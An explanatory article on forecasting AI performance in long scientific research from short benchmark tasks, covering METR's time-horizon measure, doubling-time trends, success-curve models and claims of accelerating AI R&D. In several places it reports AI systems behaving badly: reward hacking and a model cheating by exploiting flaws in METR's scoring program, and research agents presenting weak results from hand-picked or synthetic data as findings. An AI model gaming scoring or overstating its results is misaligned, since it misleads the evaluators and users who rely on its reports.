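# Forecasting AI Performance on Long Scientific Research from Performance on Short Expert Tasks

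## Short tasks, research projects and what a forecast must connect

Forecasting AI performance on long scientific research from performance on short expert tasks means using results on tasks that take a qualified person minutes or hours to estimate how well AI systems will do work that takes people months or years. Short tests are plentiful. Most belong to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Research projects are slow and expensive to grade, so few results on them exist, although the most consequential forecasts are about such projects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that many predictions of explosive AI progress assume AI systems will soon do AI research themselves. They call the evidence on whether AI can answer open-ended research questions thin.

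### One question and one project

GPQA is a typical science benchmark. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), capable people from outside the field got only 34% right, after spending more than half an hour on average with free use of the web. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject got 65%. When the benchmark came out in November 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39%, according to *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Artificial Analysis' current *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* table, which covers the 198 hardest questions, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%.

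One biology problem in FrontierScience, a newer benchmark from OpenAI, shows how short a hard question can be. Cells that have received a certain drug produce an RNA product about 2,000 base pairs long, instead of the 2,300 predicted from the gene's sequence. When the cells also receive a second drug, the longer product returns. The solver must identify what mainly drives the change in splicing, and the expected answer is "RNA polymerase elongation rate". Coding tasks can also be short and self-contained. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes a task to write a script that converts data files from one format to another, working out the rules from examples, which takes a skilled person 56 minutes.

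If the biology problem came from a laboratory, somebody would first have had to decide that this gene deserved a year of work. *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning* lists recognising that a problem exists as the first process in scientific reasoning, and defining the problem as the second. For example, a cluster of patients with coughs and some unusual additional symptoms becomes a research question only when someone asks whether a known virus could explain them. Tests of AI mostly leave this stage out. The goal usually comes with the task, which *InquiTree* (2026) describes as casting the AI system as a technician. The test by Kirgis and colleagues comes unusually close to a whole project, but it too began after this stage. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave them to AI agents (systems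 that act through software tools over many steps), and had the papers' authors grade the results.

The next step is to design the work by deciding what evidence would settle the question and which controls would rule out a less interesting explanation. The agents' proposals at this step closely resembled the authors' own. But the agents then tested those proposals on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings, so a plausible plan was poor evidence that the study would be sound.

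They were better at carrying out the work, and they completed all the engineering without human help. However, *ARE-bench* (2026), which draws its tasks from researchers' ongoing projects, found execution among the hardest stages for all seven models it tested. The two results may be compatible, because an agent that joins a project halfway has to respect what other people have already decided, a constraint it does not face when it starts with an empty workspace.

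A researcher also has to notice failure and know when to stop defending an idea. A faint band on a gel, for example, may be a discovery or a contaminated sample. Both agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach afterwards. *Into the Unknown* (2026), in which agents wrote follow-ups to papers from US national laboratories, likewise traces failures to lenient checking and too little backtracking, and *ResearchGym* (2026) reports overconfidence in weak hypotheses. Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in these three studies, but all three found a weakness that a question with a four-word answer would hardly expose.

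Finally, the researcher has to persuade others, and reviewers are inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A single accepted AI-written paper is therefore weak evidence of research ability, especially since a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

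### What separates the two

Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tried to quantify how test tasks differ from real work. They listed 16 features that make work "messy", such as scarce resources, unclear scoring or a changing environment, and counted how many each of their longer tasks had. The average was 3.2 and no task exceeded 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point went with a success rate roughly 8% lower than a task's length alone would predict. They also found that performance improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which gives some support to extending the trend. But a research paper lies outside the range they measured, so a forecast about research has to extrapolate in messiness as well as in length.

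METR's central measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate (50% unless another is given). In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR counts a task as long only if later steps depend on what earlier steps turned up, as in debugging a complex system where each repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can attend to at once and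 what a system retains between sessions can vary independently, so a larger memory does not necessarily mean a longer horizon.

A programmer can run the file-conversion script and see within seconds whether it works. A research idea may take months to fail, and even then the cause may be unclear. This delay affects training as well as testing. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI systems may therefore improve fastest on the kind of work for which benchmarks are easiest to build.

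Whether a result can be scored at all is a separate question from how soon it can be scored. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) points out that most science benchmarks use tasks with known answers, which research by definition does not have. Wang and colleagues moved partway towards open-ended work by commissioning research sub-problems, alongside olympiad-style questions with a single answer. Each sub-problem should take a scientist at least three to five hours, and answers to these were marked on a ten-point scale with seven as a pass. GPT-5.2, the best model in their tests, scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research problems. Newer models will have raised both figures. METR had the same difficulty in November 2026, when it published an update with a title describing capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities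 are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI agents' success fitted the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'. An hour of time horizon is therefore closer to an hour of work by a newcomer than by someone who knows the project. *ARE-bench* suggests how much project context matters. Three of its models passed about 69% of tasks when graders checked only the requested deliverable and general good practice. When graders also took the project's history and existing files into account, the same models passed between 28.4% and 40.0%.

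Finally, much science depends on physical experiments, and short tests are least useful for forecasting performance on these. One of Wang and colleagues' chemistry problems requires explaining a two-stage route to an electrically conducting polymer, but not making the polymer. Virtual laboratories exist, but *InquiTree* notes that their physics and tools are simpler than those of real laboratories. In January 2026 a researcher at METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes (METR (2026)). Experiments also take time that even excellent judgement can't eliminate, such as the time cells need to grow.

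### Three durations

Forecasts of AI performance on long research often conflate three lengths of time: how long a skilled person would need for the work, how long the AI system runs, and how long other people take to accept the result.

The time horizon measures how much sequential human labour an AI system can replace with a 50% chance of success. It refers only to the time a skilled person would need, and METR has had to correct the widespread belief that it is how long a system can work alone. The meaning is less clear for very long horizons. METR's researcher asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. METR's tasks cannot resolve this question because they involve no exchanges with a human along the way.

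AI agents typically finish the tasks they can complete several times faster than people do, and extra time may not help them with tasks they cannot do. *Into the Unknown* found that longer runs did not necessarily produce better papers. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had six days to work on questions that had occupied the original authors for months, and they finished with hours to spare, having used less than half of their main computing budget. We can therefore infer little about the difficulty of what an AI system achieved from the fact that it worked on a problem for a week.

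The time a finding takes to be accepted is separate from the time the research takes. A proof that software can check line by line may be accepted quickly, which matters for the AI proofs announced for Millennium Prize Problems, but most findings must first be replicated and used by others. The Nobel Prize is an extreme case. *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008) cites an older count in which only four physics prizes came within a year of the discovery and the average lag was about 12 years. *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) found the lag growing in every discipline, and *Interdisciplinarity* (2018) puts it at around 20 years. Uncertainty about a finding seems to lengthen the wait. According to *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025), the committee took more than twice as long when scientists established that something existed before they understood what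 it was as when the order was reversed. At a 20-year lag, a discovery that an AI system made in 2027 would bring a prize in about 2047, so a forecast of a Nobel Prize for AI work by 2030 depends largely on how quickly the committee acts.

### From a score to a prediction

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, for instance a 30% chance that it happens by the end of 2028. A median forecast gives the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Half of the probability lies after that date, so the forecaster isn't proved wrong if it passes without the event. The median of a group is the middle one of its members' answers, which can hide wide disagreement. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match what happens over many forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events they put at 70% occur. Resolution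 criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened, by what date and according to whom.

Getting from test scores to a claim about scientific discovery takes several inferences, and Kwa and colleagues made most of them in a single paper. They computed time horizons from scores on 170 tasks and fitted a trend in which the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending the trend gave a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A system with that horizon might not be able to complete month-long projects outside the test suite, and they made their forecast about real software work conditional on the results carrying over. They chose one month partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month to work would also surpass humans at making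 novel scientific discoveries. But Ngo was describing a general system, and a footnote in the paper limits its forecast to software tasks.

The most disputed step is the one from the trend to whole projects. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research task that AI can handle, and that the gap is widening. He disputes what the benchmark scores imply, not the scores themselves. Uncertainty also compounds across the steps of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to the trend continuing, 80% to it then carrying over to whole projects, and 80% to successful projects then yielding important discoveries. The chance that all three hold is about 51%, although discoveries might still come by some other route.

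Even a well-supported claim about discoveries needs precise terms before anyone can check it. "AI will make major scientific discoveries by 2030" doesn't specify what counts as major, how much of the work people may do, or who decides. A checkable version would name the field, require that the AI system choose the method and carry out the analysis, appoint judges in advance, and set a deadline for them to confirm the result. The deadline must leave time for the result to be accepted, or the forecast may fail even though the discovery was made on schedule.

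## How task length is measured and extrapolated

A forecast of this kind begins by converting test results into a time horizon, which is measured in human working time and so has no upper limit. Percentage scores are awkward to extrapolate because a benchmark stops at 100% and a rise from 60% to 80% has no fixed meaning outside the test. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), which announced the paper by Kwa and colleagues, gave another reason for using working time. AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step, so a task's length should be a good indicator of whether they could complete it.

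### From timed people to a curve

METR first hires specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average would. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. About four people typically attempt each task, according to Fithian. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid successes and used an expert's estimate instead.

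An AI system then attempts every task, usually six or eight times, and a scoring program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting a pass without doing the task as intended.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. METR (2026) set out the formula in a March analysis of its own modelling choices:

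p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. Each AI system has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, the change in the odds of success depends only on the ratio between task lengths, so going from one hour to two multiplies the odds by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

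METR's March figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 give a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and imply a slope of about 0.6. With those values, the formula predicts success on 82% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 40% at 24-hour tasks. With the same horizon and a slope of 1, it predicts 92% and 33%. Systems with equal horizons can therefore differ a lot in reliability, which is why METR also publishes an 80% horizon.

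AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures can lengthen the estimated horizon. The fitted curve has to flatten to allow for them, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by altering Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Using a single slope for all AI systems reduces the problem, and both METR and Fithian found that it predicts results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes do.

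### Three doubling times from one chart

Kwa and colleagues estimated their seven-month doubling time by plotting the horizons of the leading models against their release dates. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original measurements with a new version, Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11% to 320 minutes. These changes make the trend steeper because they lower the early points and raise the later ones.

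METR now gives three doubling times. The figure is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. (The 196-day figure still uses the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.)

The start date makes such a difference because growth was uneven. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-4o came out 14 months later and reached only about 5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 18 months after that with 320 minutes, which is six doublings averaging three months each. A line fitted from 2023 averages the slow year with the faster growth that followed. Starting in 2024 leaves out most of the slow period, while starting in 2019 adds several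 more years of slower growth.

Part of the evidence for the shorter doubling times came after the original forecast. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors at METR noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the paper appeared. That works out to a doubling every three and a half months, about twice as fast as the paper's long-run trend.

There are also reasons to be careful with the 89-day figure. It is based on the fewest models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it, while the interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days. Fithian also found that AI systems get from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones comparatively easily. The 2024 fit starts within that range, with GPT-4o, so it probably overstates the pace of underlying improvement somewhat. Fithian does not dispute the exponential growth itself. Developers may also have gained a one-off benefit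 from spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which case progress could slow once that spending stops growing so fast.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Its software had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow and overstated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, so the correction hardly affects a trend that covers six or more doublings, but it shows that the latest point on the chart depends on statistical choices much more than the older points do.

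METR published its newest release on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, which is close to the 131-day figure.

### What the trend implies for a month and a year of work

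In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Suppose, then, that the best system of mid-March 2026 had a horizon of exactly 16 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, which takes 3.4 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 10.4). A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, which takes 7.0 doublings. Multiplying the number of doublings by each doubling time and adding the result to mid-March 2026 gives the dates.

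| Doubling time | Models included | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024 | January 2027 | late 2027 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | since 2019 | January 2028 | December 2029 |

Even the latest date for the working month comes before the range that Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025. The bottom row has the same doubling time as theirs, but the starting point is now much higher than their trend would have predicted.

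An error in the starting horizon shifts every date in a row equally, but an error in the doubling time shifts the dates for longer targets more. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 8 hours, every target needs one more doubling, so its date moves later by 89, 131 or 196 days, depending on the row. The dates in the fastest and slowest rows are one year apart for the working month and two years apart for the working year.

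METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. A November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), instead carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the 131-day rate.

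METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this. If METR did this, the measured times for long tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need, and the recent horizons are too low compared with the early ones. That would alter the doubling time.

### Thin data at the long end

No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so a working month is more than five times as long as the longest task. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more and estimated the lengths of the other 26. METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report, shortly after the expansion.

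Measurements of how long tasks take humans are imprecise. METR calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest are therefore likely to rank that high partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the best systems. One correction for this noise lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, although METR warned against relying on the exact number.

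ErnestScribbler found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who gave up, many of whom would have needed longer. Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections come from different analyses, so they can't simply be added together, but they give little reason to think the published horizons are wrong in a particular direction.

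A handful of tasks can also change a model's measured horizon. Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, if METR leaves out the tasks whose contents are public. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were genuine. Because METR has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

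Cheating adds a problem that more tasks would not necessarily solve. In June 2026 METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said that its own figures were not robust, because they depended on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the curve and gives a shorter horizon than counting them as successes. Neither choice is obviously right, because a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring program has not shown whether it can do the task.

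Because there are too few long tasks to measure long time horizons directly, some forecasters estimate them from another measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Among the models METR tested, an increase of about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success, according to Naam. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models available could complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. This estimate is a useful stopgap, but it assumes that a relationship observed on shorter tasks still holds on longer ones, which direct measurements were supposed to test.

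### Other domains and real work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work, METR estimated horizons in other domains and found similar exponential trends, although the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so an AI system might handle day-long tasks in one occupation and fail at tasks of a few minutes in another.

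A model's time horizon can be much shorter for physical work than for software. Under the original measurements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a software horizon of 122 minutes, about 60 times METR's rough estimate of two minutes for the same model making coffee. That difference is almost six doublings. If the horizon for physical tasks doubled every 131 days, it would reach 122 minutes in a little over two years. If it doubled every 196 days, it would take a little over three. But it may not grow at either rate. A forecast for laboratory biology therefore needs a starting horizon and a doubling time for laboratory work, which the software chart does not provide.

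Even within AI research, benchmark results do not carry over directly to real tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported in November 2026 how often coding agents completed its researchers' actual tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

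METR's formula can turn these percentages into approximate horizons. Using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, which falls between METR's estimates of 131 and 196 days. The calculation is crude because it uses only two ranges at each date, but it suggests that the horizon for real research work was much shorter than 16 hours in March 2026 and was growing at a pace broadly similar to METR's estimates.

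The fitted slope also flattened from about 1.0 to 0.7, which means that OpenAI's agents improved mostly on tasks they had usually failed and became only slightly more reliable on short ones. Naam uses an 80% success rate and finds that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts. The two results are compatible, and which matters more depends on whether a project can tolerate frequent failures at individual steps.

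### Extending the horizon to a threshold

Knowing that an AI system has a horizon of one month or one year is not enough to forecast what it would accomplish. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, tried to connect the two in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

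The "time horizon extension" method forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply. The forecaster chooses a threshold for the time horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR-style tasks, then counts the doublings between the current horizon and that threshold. The forecaster combines this count with a doubling time to get a date, then adjusts the date for the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research in the meantime. Because every input is uncertain, the forecaster uses ranges of values and runs many simulations to produce a spread of dates.

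Forecasters have to choose the threshold by judgment, because no experiment supplies it. Someone who thinks that a system able to complete month-long benchmark tasks could also run a software project will choose a month, while someone who thinks that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real projects will compensate by choosing a longer threshold, perhaps several years, or by applying a separate conversion factor to the horizon. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every 131 days, it reaches one working month in June 2027, one working year in September 2028 and ten working years in November 2029. Each tenfold increase in the threshold adds 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months.

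The forecast is therefore less sensitive to the threshold than one might expect, which is a strength of the method because nobody knows the threshold to within a factor of ten. But the calculation holds only if the trend continues for all ten or so doublings and if there is some task length at which good performance on METR-style tasks is enough for a superhuman coder. If a superhuman coder also needs abilities that these tasks never test, such as judging which project is worth doing, no horizon would be long enough. This objection applies more strongly to a threshold for scientific research.

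### Could growth be faster than exponential?

The horizon's doubling time stays constant under exponential growth and shrinks with each doubling under superexponential growth. The argument for expecting superexponential growth is that an AI system that matched skilled people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if AI systems ever get to that point, their measured horizons must at some stage grow faster than exponentially.

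To move from one-hour tasks to two-day tasks, an AI system may have to learn planning, record-keeping and recovery from its own mistakes, but moving from one-year projects to two-year projects may require very little that is new. If later doublings of task length require fewer new skills, they should come faster. Doublings should also speed up if AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

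A modest acceleration has large effects over time. Suppose that the first doubling after March 2026 takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time horizon then reaches one working month only about seven weeks earlier than with a constant doubling time, but it reaches one working year in January 2028 instead of September 2028. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 1,310 days, so the horizon would become infinite in October 2029. With a constant doubling time, it would still be under ten working years at that point.

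METR replies that an exponential fits the record better. Kwa and colleagues compared it with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, and the exponential fit much better than either for models released between 2019 and March 2025. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small changes in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This reply is weaker now than when METR first made it, because the comparison covers no models released after March 2025 and METR itself observed that the long-run trend looked slightly less straight after the January 2026 update.

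Early tests of the superexponential forecast gave mixed results. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of that year. The commenter called the result strong evidence against the forecast and could not see how any model would close the gap in time. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, only a few months behind the line. In the fast scenario, however, models could do tasks that take people months by November 2026, which is well beyond Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours.

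The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks in 2026. Anthropic's scores on its own version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. If the link between index points and horizons held, growth at that rate would nearly halve the doubling time of horizons.

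Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". Naam adds that part of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that more spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster pace.

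Even if METR's conclusion is right, a single increase in speed does not establish superexponential growth. The before-and-after comparison would look the same if growth had switched once, in 2024, from a slower exponential to a faster one. Growth is superexponential only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, and testing that will require measuring several more doublings on tasks long enough to detect them.

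## From success on single tasks to success on a whole project

Most research projects are much longer than any current time horizon, so a forecaster needs to know how quickly the chance of success falls as work gets longer. The simplest approach treats a project as a series of steps that must all succeed, and assumes that failing one step doesn't change the chance of failing another. If an AI system gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, and its chance of getting 500 steps right is less than 1%.

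Small gains in accuracy per step therefore have large effects. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps H that a system can complete with probability s if it gets each step right with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a 50% success rate, H is 69 steps for an accuracy of 99%, 138 steps for 99.5% and 693 steps for 99.9%. A rise from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a benchmark, yet it doubles the length of work the system can finish. Progress can therefore seem to slow on short tests while the feasible length of work keeps growing, which is the illusion in the paper's title. For the same reason, short tests are a poor basis for calculating long-run success. A benchmark that puts accuracy at 99%, give or take half a percentage point, is compatible with an H of 46 to 138 steps.

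### A half-life for AI agents

Real work rarely divides into countable steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by assuming that an AI agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms behave in the same way, and the 50% time horizon h plays the part of a half-life. The chance of success on a task of length t is then:

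p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. So an agent with a one-day horizon, meaning a 50% chance of completing a day's work, has a 25% chance of completing two days' work in a row.

Ord drew these curves over the results that Kwa and colleagues had published and judged, without a formal statistical comparison, that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about three times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Across all the AI systems they tested, however, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

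The constant-hazard model was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes), so a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR estimated 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

The 27 minutes is an estimate that METR reads off a fitted curve. Both horizons come from the same curve, so doing better on very long tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon even if its results on shorter tasks stay the same. The statistical penalty that METR removed in March 2026 had also pushed 80% horizons down. When METR tried other reasonable curves, the 80% horizons of recent models rose by up to 100%. But even if the true figure for Opus 4.5 were twice as high, it would be 54 minutes, well short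 of 93.

### Three curves and a 48-hour project

A logistic curve can match both of METR's time horizons for Opus 4.5, which are 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. In METR's formula, the 80% horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, so these figures give a slope of about 0.585.

A Weibull curve can match them too. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with this curve, which adds a parameter k to the constant-hazard formula:

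p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the curve falls more slowly at long task lengths, as it would if an agent became less likely to fail the further it got. Hamilton found values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI systems and 0.37 for people. Ord withdrew his hypothesis of a constant hazard in February 2026 because of these results. The two published horizons for Opus 4.5 imply a k of about 0.48.

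The choice of curve matters most for projects much longer than the horizon. For Opus 4.5, a project ten times as long as the horizon would take a person about 48 hours. The last column of the table assumes ten independent attempts and a perfect checker, which accepts every correct result and rejects every wrong one.

| Curve | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
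| Constant hazard | 0.1% | 1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.48 | 12% | 74% |
| Logistic, slope 0.585 | 21% | 90% |

All three curves have the same 50% horizon, but their predicted chances of success range from one in a thousand to one in five. Even the predictions of the Weibull and logistic curves, which also share an 80% horizon, differ by almost a factor of two. Nobody has validated any of the curves at this length, because METR's longest task is under 30 hours. Results on the shorter tasks don't establish which curve is most accurate either. Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves on 14 language models, and each curve fitted seven of the models better.

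Hamilton's fit for Opus 4.5, which uses all the model's results and not just the two horizons, gave a k similar to that of other AI agents. Ord had expected a lower value, closer to that of humans, and was "pretty puzzled", although he thought noise might explain the result. With a k of 0.6, the chance of completing the 48-hour project is 6% in one attempt and 48% at least once in ten attempts.

Forecasts that require high reliability are just as uncertain. Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, a gap of 6.1 doublings, or a little over two years if horizons double every 131 days. With a logistic slope of 0.585, the gap is 11.3 doublings, or about four years. Ord notes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. METR estimates that measuring the 99% horizon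 would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, which is more than its whole suite contains.

### Do agents become more reliable, or are some tasks easier?

Success rates can fall slowly with task length even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for their length and half are hard, and that an agent's half-life is ten hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones. The hazard within each task is constant. Across all the tasks, the agent's 50% horizon is 2.6 hours. A single constant hazard with that horizon would give a 7% success rate on ten-hour tasks, but the actual rate is 25%, because the agent still completes half of the easy ones.

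Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that horizon curves like METR's can never rule it out, however precisely anyone measures them. Differences between tasks can also affect the published horizons. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalysed the data with a separate difficulty for each task, which changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

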